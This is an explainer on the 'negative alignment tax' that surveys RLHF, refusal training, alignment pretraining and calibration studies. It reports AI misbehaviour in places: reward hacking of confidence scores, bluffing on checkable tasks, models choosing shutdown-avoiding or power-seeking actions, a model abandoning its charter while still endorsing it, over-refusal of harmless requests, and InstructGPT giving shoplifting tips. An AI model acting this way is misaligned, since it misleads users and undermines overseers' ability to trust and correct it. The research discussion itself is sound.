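# Negative alignment tax: when making AI safer also makes it more useful

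## What is an alignment tax, and what would make it negative?

An alignment tax is the money, time or performance that developers give up by building an AI system that does what people intend rather than one that may not. Researchers call the tax negative when the aligned system performs better, or earns more, than some stated alternative. The sign matters because competing companies develop most advanced AI. A safety method that reduces a company's sales needs a law, an agreement or unusual goodwill to spread, while one that increases sales may spread without any of these. But a method that increases sales may also bring more powerful and more dangerous systems sooner.

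Alignment here means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, without harmful side effects, though definitions differ in detail. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), a paper for institutions that support alignment work, treats a system as aligned to the extent that it acts as its developer intended. Other researchers define alignment by what the system is trying to do, so an assistant with the right aim but poor skills would still count as aligned. Capability is how well a system performs tasks, regardless of their purpose, so skill at chemistry is the same capability whether it helps a student or a poisoner.

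### From text predictor to assistant

Most of the argument about negative taxes concerns large language models. A developer first trains such a model to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it continues text and does not reliably answer requests. Given a question about kidney stones, it may produce more questions on the same topic, because lists of questions are common on the web.

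The best-known way to turn a base model into an assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Jan Leike, who worked on the method at OpenAI, listed its steps in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay from around the end of 2022. The developer collects prompts (requests of the sort that users send) and has people write good answers to some of them. It trains the base model to imitate those answers. The model then writes several answers to each of a further set of prompts, and people say which they prefer. From these comparisons a second model, the reward model, learns to give any answer a score, $r$. In the usual set-up the scores translate into the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

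$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that leads by two points has about an 88% chance of being preferred. In the last stage of training, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. People then evaluate the result, and the developer usually has to debug and repeat some steps.

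This procedure doesn't separate safety from usefulness, which is the source of much of the disagreement over negative alignment taxes. The reward model learns a single score from whatever the raters preferred. That score combines clarity, correctness and harmlessness if the raters valued all three, but if the developer told them to ignore harm, the same procedure produces a model that is only helpful.

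### Christiano's tax

Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the term to an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. Christiano worked on alignment at OpenAI and eventually ran its language model alignment team, according to the podcast AXRP (2021). In the talk, he described a possible tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and one that is competent. He called the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky had written in the title of a February 2017 page that aligning an advanced AI "adds significant development time"; the page is on the reading list in the EA Forum's *Alignment tax*.

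Christiano's main slide, which he posted that October in *AI alignment landscape* (2019), divided the job of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with AI's impacts. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, pointed out in a comment that the tax applied only to alignment. This division makes a negative tax a slightly odd idea, since work that makes an AI better at its tasks falls under competence.

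The standard definition put the lowest possible tax at zero. *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the best case as "No Tax", where aligning the system loses no performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. The worst case is "Max Tax", where aligning the system destroys all its performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned AI and none. The entry expects reality to fall somewhere between. It also describes Christiano's two ways of dealing with the tax: companies and governments can be willing to accept it, or researchers can reduce it, either by making existing algorithms easier to align or by advancing algorithms that are already easier to align.

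### Performance, development and delay

Leike split the tax into three kinds, which a company would notice in different places.

A performance tax is a loss of ability. If the unaligned model scores $Z$ on some capability and the aligned version scores a lower $Z'$, the aligned model pays a tax on that capability, and it may pay one on translation and none on coding. Leike also proposed a way to put a price on the loss: the extra computing, in percent, that the aligned model needs at the moment of answering to get back to $Z$. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. (Leike's other example is a model that needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, which the essay puts at 40%. Counting only the three extra answers, as the 100% figure does, gives 30%.)

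Development taxes cover researchers' time, computing power, and pay for the people who write and compare answers. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT, the assistant OpenAI made from its base model GPT-3, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that cost did not depend on the model's size, although a more expensive model tends to justify a bigger alignment team.

The time-to-deployment tax is the delay between finishing a base model and having a version aligned well enough to release. For GPT-3 the delay was about nine months. By the time of Leike's essay, OpenAI could get a pretty good model in three months because it could reuse code and data. Leike warned against extrapolating this trend, because the existing methods will not be enough once models do work that people struggle to judge, and the delay may then grow again.

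A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* uses a parallel split into performance, cost and date, and applies it to schemes that train state-of-the-art AIs to have human values. It tentatively concludes that these schemes would be very competitive on performance, fairly competitive on cost and not very competitive on date. Under Leike's definitions, only the performance tax can be negative, because further training always takes some money and time. The overall tax is negative if the gain in performance outweighs both.

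### Below zero

Leike's essay already mentions negative performance taxes. Alignment training sometimes raised scores on standard benchmarks, but Leike thought the larger gain was that people found the models far easier to use, which those benchmarks don't measure. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size.

*Pop culture alignment research and taxes*, a blog post from 2022, discusses the first such results, which the AI company Anthropic called "alignment bonuses". It explains them by arguing that safety is partly a capability, because a system that is not safe at all is not useful either. The post compares AI to cars, which were at first so dangerous that making them safer was central to making them useful. Later safety features made the ride less pleasant, and manufacturers now leave out some that would save lives. If AI follows the same course, a negative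 tax measured early is weak evidence about the tax later on. The post also offers a sceptical reading, in which RLHF provides no safety worth mentioning and so the word "tax" does not apply to it.

The fullest statement of the idea is *The case for a negative alignment tax*, published in September 2024 by AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research. It defines a negative tax as one where an AI system is more capable *by virtue of* its alignment properties. This excludes coincidental improvements. If a company releases a safety filter and a better search tool together, its product becomes safer and more useful, but this isn't a negative tax because the filter didn't make the product more useful.

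AE Studio thinks a negative tax would be better than No Tax, under which a developer neither loses nor gains by aligning its system. Because companies have enormous financial incentives to build more capable AI, AE Studio would prefer alignment methods that those same incentives lead developers to adopt. In the best case it can imagine, a method would eliminate the risk of human extinction from AI and improve capabilities so clearly that nobody could compete without it. AE Studio does not say that any existing method comes close. It offers RLHF as an early and imperfect example, calls the idea fairly speculative, and warns about developers who pass off plain capability gains as safety work.

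AE Studio came to the question through a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals, and about 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work with "some probability" of advancing capabilities. A commenter objected that both statements are extreme, which seems right. Anyone who thinks the two goals overlap even slightly should reject the first, and "some probability" in the second could mean one in a million. The survey is decent evidence that few alignment researchers want a complete taboo on work that might advance capabilities, but very weak evidence that they expect negative taxes.

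### Does the safety part pay for itself?

The most important objection in the comments on AE Studio's post is that a technique may improve both alignment and capability while the part of it that is strictly about safety still carries an alignment tax.

The commenter's example is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks through a series of actions, with a script that makes it think through the consequences of each action before taking it. The developer can have it check whether the action will work, whether it will hurt anyone, or both. Thinking ahead makes the agent better at its job. But checking for both harm and success takes slightly longer than checking for success alone, and the extra time is a small positive tax. The commenter applied the same reasoning to RLHF. If developers told raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harmlessness, the resulting model should be at least as capable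 as one trained for both. It would also stop refusing requests, and users often complain about refusals.

AE Studio replied by separating techniques that a developer can use for either goal from techniques that inherently improve both. It put the agent's script in the first group and RLHF in the second, because every major lab uses RLHF, including some that hardly seem to care about alignment. But this wide use shows only that RLHF as a whole benefits developers. The harm-avoiding part may not, and a developer can remove it and keep the rest.

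AE Studio makes a stronger point when it says that the difference between GPT-4 and its base model goes far beyond refusals. Alignment, as ordinarily defined, includes following instructions, so a model that has learned to follow them is both more aligned and more useful. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* goes further and classes safety and alignment as AI capabilities. But the tax is then negative almost by definition. As another commenter observed, an AI that ignores its instructions is neither useful nor aligned, so the two terms mean much the same thing. The same commenter gave an example of a real tax, in which a base model sometimes writes professional code with a deliberate hidden flaw, while an aligned model reliably writes clean code at a novice's level. The dispute is over the part of alignment that customers would not miss or would pay to remove.

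### The comparison fixes the sign

Write $V$ for performance. The tax against a given alternative is then

$$\text{tax} = V(\text{alternative}) - V(\text{aligned system})$$

The alignment tax cannot be negative if the aligned system is compared with the best system anyone could build with the same knowledge and resources and no concern for alignment. Someone building without that concern could still have built the aligned system. In this sense, No Tax is the best case. The tax can be negative only if the aligned system is compared with something less than the best.

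An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a company tests its models on 100 user requests. Its base model gives 40 usable answers. Its aligned model, trained from that base by RLHF with raters who rewarded both helpfulness and harmlessness, gives 70. A second model, trained the same way on the same budget but with raters who rewarded only helpfulness, gives 75. The company's best option would have been to spend half the budget on helpfulness training and half on a document search tool, which would have given 80 usable answers.

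| Alternative | Its usable answers | Aligned model | Alignment tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 70 | −30 |
| Twin trained only to be helpful | 75 | 70 | +5 |
| Best other use of the same money | 80 | 70 | +10 |

All three figures are correct. The company can use the comparison with the base model to decide whether to sell the aligned model or the raw one, and it won't need persuading. If it could leave out the safety part, the comparison with the twin shows how much that part reduces the model's usefulness. Even this amount depends on what the company counts as a loss. It may not count the five lost answers if they were instructions for burglary, but its customers will if they were answers to ordinary medical questions that the aligned model wrongly refused.

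A commenter on AE Studio's post also compared alignment with other uses of the money, arguing that a lab pays a tax whenever it spends on alignment despite knowing a cheaper way to improve capabilities. AE Studio answered that some alignment techniques might be the most cost-effective way to improve certain capabilities. That could happen, and it would bring this tax to zero, because the lab would already be putting the money to its best use. The tax could count as negative only when compared with the options the lab had before somebody invented the technique.

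A fourth comparison is between the difficulty of building a safe transformative AI, meaning one that would change society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and the difficulty of building a dangerous one. Another commenter pointed out that alignment work can improve present systems on average while safe transformative AI remains the harder thing to build, and called it "way too hasty" to describe this situation as optimistic. Suppose the dangerous kind is ten years away and the safe kind twelve, and sales of a well-behaved assistant pay for research that brings both forward by two years. The assistant's alignment tax is negative, but the safe kind still arrives two years after the dangerous kind, and there is less time to close the gap. AE Studio accepted the distinction. It bases its hope on techniques that would steer developers towards the safe kind in particular, and did not claim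 that better products alone would do this.

### Two arguments from the same fact

The hopeful argument is that companies adopt profitable methods. AE Studio assumes that companies will keep building more capable AI despite warnings about the risks. If so, the safety methods most likely to be used in those systems are the ones that a company with no interest in safety would want anyway.

One concern is that alignment methods that make models more profitable also help firms develop AI faster. A method that lifts a model from 40 usable answers to 70 makes it worth selling, and the revenue can fund a more capable successor. A critic commenting on AE Studio's post argued that RLHF makes AI more valuable, which encourages people to produce more of it, and that this makes things worse while the alignment problem remains unsolved. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI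 takeover*, Christiano discussed whether he regrets inventing RLHF.

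## Have alignment methods made AI models better?

Both arguments assume that alignment training makes a model more useful, but that depends on the part of the training. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) defined an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless, and alignment training often aims at all three at once. Training models to follow instructions has made them far more useful. Training them to refuse harmful requests usually makes them at least a little less useful, and occasionally much less. Honesty training can make them more or less useful, depending on how the developer scores honesty.

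### The first bonus

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tested a prompt, which is about the mildest alignment method there is. They wrote 14 conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate, and put them before each test question. They compared each model with and without the prompt, using models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training; models with more of them are usually more capable).

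On two sets of programming problems, the prompt made the small models significantly worse, presumably by confusing them. The two largest models, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, got noticeably better. On Lambada, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size, but the formatting of the questions affected scores far more. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger alignment methods might still hurt performance.

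### Following instructions

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used a stronger method, RLHF, to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors served as raters, and the resulting models had 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Raters then compared answers to requests from customers whose data wasn't used in training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters.

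Some of this gap exists because a base model has to infer what the user wants. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt with a few worked examples, InstructGPT's share of wins fell from 85% to 71%. For a customer who knows how to write prompts, 71% is the relevant figure, and InstructGPT still wins by a wide margin.

The paper also comes close to comparing RLHF with the best other use of the money. The researchers trained two other versions of GPT-3 on public collections of language tasks phrased as instructions, one on FLAN and one on T0, using about a million examples from each. This method also teaches a model to follow instructions, but without asking anyone which answers they prefer. Raters chose InstructGPT over the FLAN model 78% of the time and over the T0 model 79% of the time. The RLHF run took less than 2% of the computing that went into GPT-3, though this figure leaves out the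 raters' pay and the researchers' time.

Results on standard benchmarks were different. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt. Higher scores are better.

| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with ordinary text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with some arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
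| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The middle column shows a large performance tax. RLHF trained the model to answer customers' requests in ways raters liked, and nothing in the procedure protected its ability to translate. Pairing each adjustment towards a higher reward with one towards predicting text from GPT-3's original training data recovered most of the losses and hardly changed what raters thought of the answers, though it roughly doubled the training time. Penalising the model more heavily for drifting away from GPT-3 was simpler but did not work, even at 100 times the usual strength.

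Mixing ordinary text into the training only partly reversed the losses. Without worked examples in the prompt, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 under plain RLHF and rose only to 15.2 with the added text. How much this matters depends on what the customer uses the model for. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. InstructGPT would have been worse than GPT-3 for a translation business, but it was better for most other customers.

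InstructGPT is weaker evidence about safety in the narrow sense, because Ouyang and colleagues did not train it to refuse anything. Asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it suggested going to less busy parts of the store and switching bar codes. Asked for maximally biased text, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 did (0.40 against 0.29 on an automatic scale). So the 85% figure shows that customers' requests went better with a model that follows instructions, but not whether customers would want a model that sometimes declines.

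### Adding harmlessness

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected two sets of comparisons to train models to be both helpful and harmless. In one, people asked the model for help and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, people tried to provoke it into bad behaviour and marked the more harmful answer. The researchers then applied RLHF to models of up to 52 billion parameters and compared each with its base model on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and language.

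Small models got worse on average after RLHF, which Bai and colleagues call "severe 'alignment taxes'". The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters got better when the prompt contained no worked examples, and did about as well as before when it contained some. The large models beat their base models on every test but one, a trivia quiz. RLHF also made large models better at programming if they had already had extra training on code, although the feedback contained hardly any code. Bai and colleagues gave "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training compromises capabilities.

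The gain mostly disappeared when the base model had examples to copy, and part of InstructGPT's lead disappeared in the same way. This suggests that the training made existing abilities easier to use more than it added new ones. The distinction hardly matters to most users, since they don't write worked examples.

Some of the crossover from a tax on small models to a bonus for large ones could come from the experiment's set-up. The feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited large models better. The format used for multiple-choice questions also tends to help large models and hurt small ones. However, the 2021 prompt experiment had found a similar crossover on code.

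The "almost-categorical no" comes from a comparison with the base model. The same paper shows a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness when the comparison is with a model trained only to be helpful. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. An earlier version of the assistant was very hard to provoke but not very helpful, because a reply like "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and scores well on every harmful request. The researchers partly fixed this by increasing the share of ordinary requests in the training data.

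The trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness was also smaller in larger models. Making harmlessness count ten times as heavily in training the reward model lowered its accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% at the smallest size and by 1.5% at the largest. One plausible reason is that larger models are better at telling dangerous requests from those that only sound dangerous, which would let them refuse the dangerous ones and still help with the rest.

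Other researchers got worse results from RLHF on general skills. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which RLHF reduced performance on translation, reading comprehension and question answering, much the same areas as at OpenAI. Model merging, which combines the parameters of different versions of a model, was the best remedy they tried, but according to the survey a slight loss remained.

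### When reasoning models learn to refuse

By 2025 the leading models were reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when such a model then learns to refuse. The researchers used s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model that others had made from an ordinary assistant, Qwen-32B-instruct. They trained two copies of it, each for five passes through a different set of 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. Every answer in the first set, DirectRefusal, consisted of the same short piece of reasoning and a refusal. The answers in the second set, SafeChain, included long chains of reasoning.

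The reasoning tests were AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition), GPQA (PhD-level science questions) and MATH-500 (a broader set of mathematics problems). The last column gives the percentage of 1,000 harmful prompts that got a harmful answer.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| Reasoning model | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
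| Reasoning model + DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Reasoning model + SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but halved the model's average accuracy, leaving it worse at reasoning than the assistant it was trained from. SafeChain lowered average accuracy by 7 points and removed only half of the harmful answers. Its 10-point loss on AIME amounts to just three of 30 problems, but accuracy also fell on the other two tests. The earlier reasoning training had made the model less safe, more than tripling its rate of harmful answers.

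Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when a developer trains a model for reasoning first and safety second. Even with that limit, the claim looks too strong. Five passes through a thousand examples with identical, very short reasoning would probably teach a model to stop reasoning as well as to refuse. A useful control would be a third copy of the model, trained on harmless questions with equally short reasoning. If it lost as much accuracy, the refusals themselves would not be the cause.

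Their results on other models also point to the training data. On a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by only 1 point, but harmful answers also fell less, from 51% to 42%. SafeChain's examples came from another DeepSeek model, and the researchers conjecture that safety data does less damage when it resembles what the model would have written anyway. On a third model, LIMO, SafeChain lowered the GPQA score by 8 points, and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

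The SafeChain paper reported that its data improved reasoning on some benchmarks, but Huang and colleagues found losses on all three benchmarks they used. They trained on only a subset of SafeChain, containing only harmful questions, and a broader mixture might have done less damage. It is also unclear how the length of the reasoning in safety data affects the result. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which safety training with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off, so DirectRefusal's brevity can't fully explain the damage it did to reasoning.

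### Losses of a few points

Researchers have since built many methods to avoid the loss. One freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning while the rest of the model learns to refuse. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) treats the tax as forgetting, and restricts safety training to changes that should, to a first approximation, not affect performance on general text.

Most of the losses reported in 2026 are much smaller than those Huang and colleagues found. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained three open models on safety examples in stages. It compared each with the same model after standard safety training, so the losses it reports are those that came with the *additional* safety. The rate of harmful answers to unfamiliar kinds of request fell by 13.6 percentage points, and the success rate of deliberate attacks fell by 16.5. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice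 exam covering many subjects, fell by between 0.9 and 3.0 points. The models still answered nearly all harmless requests.

*ReSI* (2026) compared four models before and after its own safety training. On GPQA, three of them held steady or improved, while the fourth, Ministral, had larger losses on reasoning and knowledge. All four got worse at following checkable instructions, by 1.3 to 2.1 points. The drop is small, but it is some evidence against the view that safety and instruction-following are one skill.

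Refusing too much also makes a model less useful, but tests of mathematics and science don't measure this. ReSI's researchers measured it with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. After safety training, two of the models answered more of these requests (one rose from 96.0% to 98.8%), and the other two answered 2.8 percentage points fewer. The first two became both safer and more willing to answer harmless requests. However, each comparison rests on a single training run, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

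### Teaching good behaviour earlier

The methods so far all correct a model after it has been trained on internet text, which includes a lot of writing about AIs that lie and seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed that training text instead. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For one version, about 1% of the text was invented documents, such as news stories, textbook chapters and fiction, in which AIs face high-stakes choices and behave well. The comparison model was trained on the same ordinary text without these documents.

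The researchers then described situations to the models and offered two actions, one of which would serve an AI that wanted to avoid shutdown or gain power. The comparison model picked that action 45% of the time, and the model with the added documents picked it 9% of the time. On questions the researchers had written no documents about, the rates were 40% and 6%. Much of the difference remained after ordinary assistant training, when the rates were 34% and 9% with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

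Training on the documents lowered the average score on seven benchmarks by 2 to 4 points. Tice and colleagues reasonably call this average loss a minimal safety tax, but some scores fell much more. The version trained on the documents throughout dropped from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on questions about everyday physical situations. Two versions that used less compute, with the documents added only near the end of training, kept most of the science score but lost 6 points on MMLU.

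Alignment may not have caused these losses. The developers of the ordinary training text had tuned it heavily on some of the same benchmarks, so adding almost anything might have lowered the scores. The project also trained a model on a similar number of documents about *badly* behaved AIs, which would be a good control, but the main benchmark comparison leaves it out. The team also had the resources for only one run of each version.

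Most developers would probably accept losing a few points for a dependably well-behaved model, but the newer evidence is mixed on whether they would get one. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents discussing the rules they were meant to follow, which substantially reduced harmful behaviour when the models acted as agents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tried to make a similar method fail. They trained a model on documents about ship dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules even when it costs money, and then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the most profitable choice agreed. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. That figure fell to 13% when the researchers replaced just 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter.

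In conversation, the altered model still endorsed the charter about as often as before. This matters for the tax because commercial training contains many examples that reward getting the job done, and even an inexpensive method has little value if a handful of them can erase its effect. Baines and colleagues note that the leading companies may apply the method differently, and better. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* points out that Tice and colleagues did not test whether the effect survives the reasoning training that leading models receive, and describes preliminary experiments on a model similar to the company's o4-mini.

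### Honesty

Honesty improved in the early RLHF experiments without much special effort. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from a given text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. Its answers were also both true and informative about twice as often on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, though the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. Bai and colleagues also found gains on TruthfulQA, and these grew with model size. Customers generally want true answers, so honesty is a natural place to look for a negative tax.

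Training a model to know how sure it should be is harder. Suppose a model gives an answer along with its confidence $c$, a number between 0 and 1. A common score, the Brier score, penalises it by $(c - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model has a chance $q$ of being right and honestly reports $c = q$, its average penalty is

$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = q(1-q)$$

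This is zero when $q = 1$ and when $q = 0$. A model can therefore get a perfect score by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in them, which is much easier than being right. If a correct answer also earns one point, the average reward becomes $q - q(1-q) = q^2$, which rises with accuracy, so deliberately wrong answers no longer get a perfect score.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that models do find this trick when trained on honest confidence alone, and recommends rewarding accuracy as well. In an experiment in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a model started at 31% accuracy. Its accuracy fell below 1% under two rewards for honest confidence alone, rose to 63–72% under three that also rewarded correct answers, and reached only 44% when correctness alone was rewarded. The 19–28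 point gap over training on correctness alone would be a large negative tax on honesty, but that comparison run may have gone badly, because a model trained only to be correct should not normally lose on correctness by so much.

A model can also be honest by declining to answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes the usual scheme, in which a right answer earns a reward, a wrong one incurs a penalty and an abstention gets nothing. If the reward is 1 and the penalty is $\lambda$, answering pays when

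$$q - \lambda(1-q) > 0, \quad \text{i.e. when} \quad q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 3, the model should answer only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right.

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions, with a 90% chance of answering each of 60 questions correctly and a 30% chance on each of the other 40. If it answers everything, it gets 66 right and 34 wrong on average. If it skips the 40 hard questions, it averages 54 right and 6 wrong. A benchmark that counts only right answers would show an alignment tax of 12 points, but a user who can't check the answers would probably prefer the model that skips. *Beyond Binary Rewards* warns that skipping may also do harm in the longer term, because a model that learns to skip hard questions during training stops practising them.

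A more capable model can need less incentive to be honest. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies when training on checkable tasks will teach a model to bluff. If honest work earns a reward $r$ with probability $p$, and a bluff always earns $b$, then honesty earns more on average when $pr > b$, or $r/b > 1/p$. In experiments on small logic problems, one model succeeded 77% of the time before this training, so the reward for honest success had to be at least 1.3 times the reward for bluffing. On harder problems, the success rate was 66% and the required ratio was about 1.5. The trained models switched between honesty and bluffing near the predicted ratios. Raising the success rate on the harder problems to 77% lowered the required ratio to 1.3. In this case capability helps alignment, whereas a negative alignment tax means that alignment helps capability, but it is another reason to doubt that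 the two must trade off.

### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* subtracts the safety-trained model's score from the pretrained model's, so a gain shows up as a negative tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which introduces another method for avoiding the loss, compares a reasoning model's scores before and after safety training and counts a tax only if the score falls. A gain counts as zero, so the tax can never be negative. The 2025 survey goes further and defines the safety tax as something that "inevitably" happens. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, notes that studies measure different things and argues for measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. The gains at Anthropic and OpenAI show that it is right not to assume one.

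The starting point matters as well. In Huang and colleagues' table, the SafeChain model is 7 points worse than the reasoning model but 15 points better than the ordinary assistant. That 15-point gain came from reasoning training, so it shouldn't be credited to safety training. InstructGPT has a milder version of the same problem, because GPT-3 had never learned to act as an assistant and so had a lot to gain. The models in most 2026 studies had already learned to follow instructions before the experiment began, so the easy gains were gone and mostly refusal was left to teach.

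An average can even change sign with the choice of tests. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) applied a safety method to four small open models and compared each with itself on five benchmarks, one of which was TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA scores rose by 9 to 14 points, and the other changes ranged from −3.7 to +3.0. With TruthfulQA in the average, all four models improved. Without it, three of the four got worse:

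| Model | Average change, all five tests | Average change without TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.7 | −1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | +3.1 | +0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +2.0 | −0.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B | +2.1 | −0.3 |

Whether this method has a negative tax therefore depends on whether truthfulness counts as alignment or as performance. The same problem affects safety benchmarks in general.

Most of these models are also tiny by current standards. Bai and colleagues warned in 2022 that alignment work on small models alone could mislead, because alignment training made their small models perform worse but their large ones perform better. The tax on refusals may well be smaller at the leading companies, which have larger models and can afford better safety data, but the studies above don't measure it in their models.

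Finally, further training on almost anything can weaken skills that it doesn't exercise. The 2026 studies of refusal training mostly compare a model with itself before the training, or with one that had a different kind of safety training. Neither comparison separates the effect of learning to refuse from the effect of more training. To do that, researchers would need a copy of the model trained for just as long on ordinary helpful answers. Some of the 1 to 3 points of lost performance now attributed to safety might turn out to come from extra training of any kind.

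## How can a gain in safety be told apart from a gain in capability?

TruthfulQA, the test that determined whether the average in *Addition by Subtraction* was positive or negative, counts as a safety benchmark, but bigger models trained on more text now tend to do better on it. A company could therefore report progress on truthfulness without having worked on it. If a safety score rises whenever models get smarter, research that raises it may not make models any safer than they would have become anyway. And if the research raised the score by making models smarter, it may also have made them more dangerous.

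A gain in safety is especially hard to tell apart from a gain in capability when a method has a negative performance tax, because the method improves both. Some of the safety gain may be what any equally large gain in capability would have brought.

### Safety beyond the default

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed a rule for separating safety gains from capability gains. They start from the view that intelligence has mixed effects on safety, because a smarter model makes fewer mistakes but can do more damage if someone misuses it or it escapes control. So a researcher who makes a model safer without making it more capable has clearly helped. If the model also becomes more capable, a by-product they call a capabilities externality, the overall effect is less clear.

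One proposed rule is that researchers should measure how far a method improves some safety metric, such as resistance to attacks. They should also measure its effect on general capabilities, such as accuracy at recognising images, and report both results. The work counts as progress if it improves safety by more than would have happened anyway as models became more capable. More cautious researchers can choose methods that hardly affect general capabilities.

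One example is anomaly detection, which means noticing when an input is unlike the training data. Among ordinary image classifiers, the more accurate ones are usually better at it. Some methods improve anomaly detection well beyond what a model's accuracy would predict. A method that mainly raises accuracy improves anomaly detection only as much as the higher accuracy would predict.

An invented example shows how the scoring could work. Suppose that among ordinary models, each extra point on a capability test comes with 0.8 extra points on a safety test. If a method raises capability by $\Delta C$ and safety by $\Delta S$, the gain beyond the default is

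$$\Delta S - 0.8\,\Delta C$$

A researcher tries two methods on the same model:

| Method | Capability gain | Safety gain | Safety gain expected by default | Gain beyond the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | +12 | +8 | +4 |
| B | 0 | +8 | 0 | +8 |

Both methods pass the basic rule, but Method B does better, and only B passes the cautious version. Method A's results look more impressive, but two thirds of its safety gain would have come with any 10-point improvement in capability.

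Hendrycks and Mazeika also speak of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", but the term is best not taken literally. A method that adds one point of safety and no capability has an infinite ratio, so it would rank above one that adds 30 points of safety and one of capability. Subtracting the expected gain avoids this problem.

If a method is compared with the model the researcher started with, its performance tax is the figure in the capability column with the sign reversed. Method A therefore has an alignment tax of −10. Hendrycks and Mazeika would record this 10-point gain as an externality, but AE Studio hopes the same gain will persuade companies to adopt the method.

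### Which safety tests follow capability?

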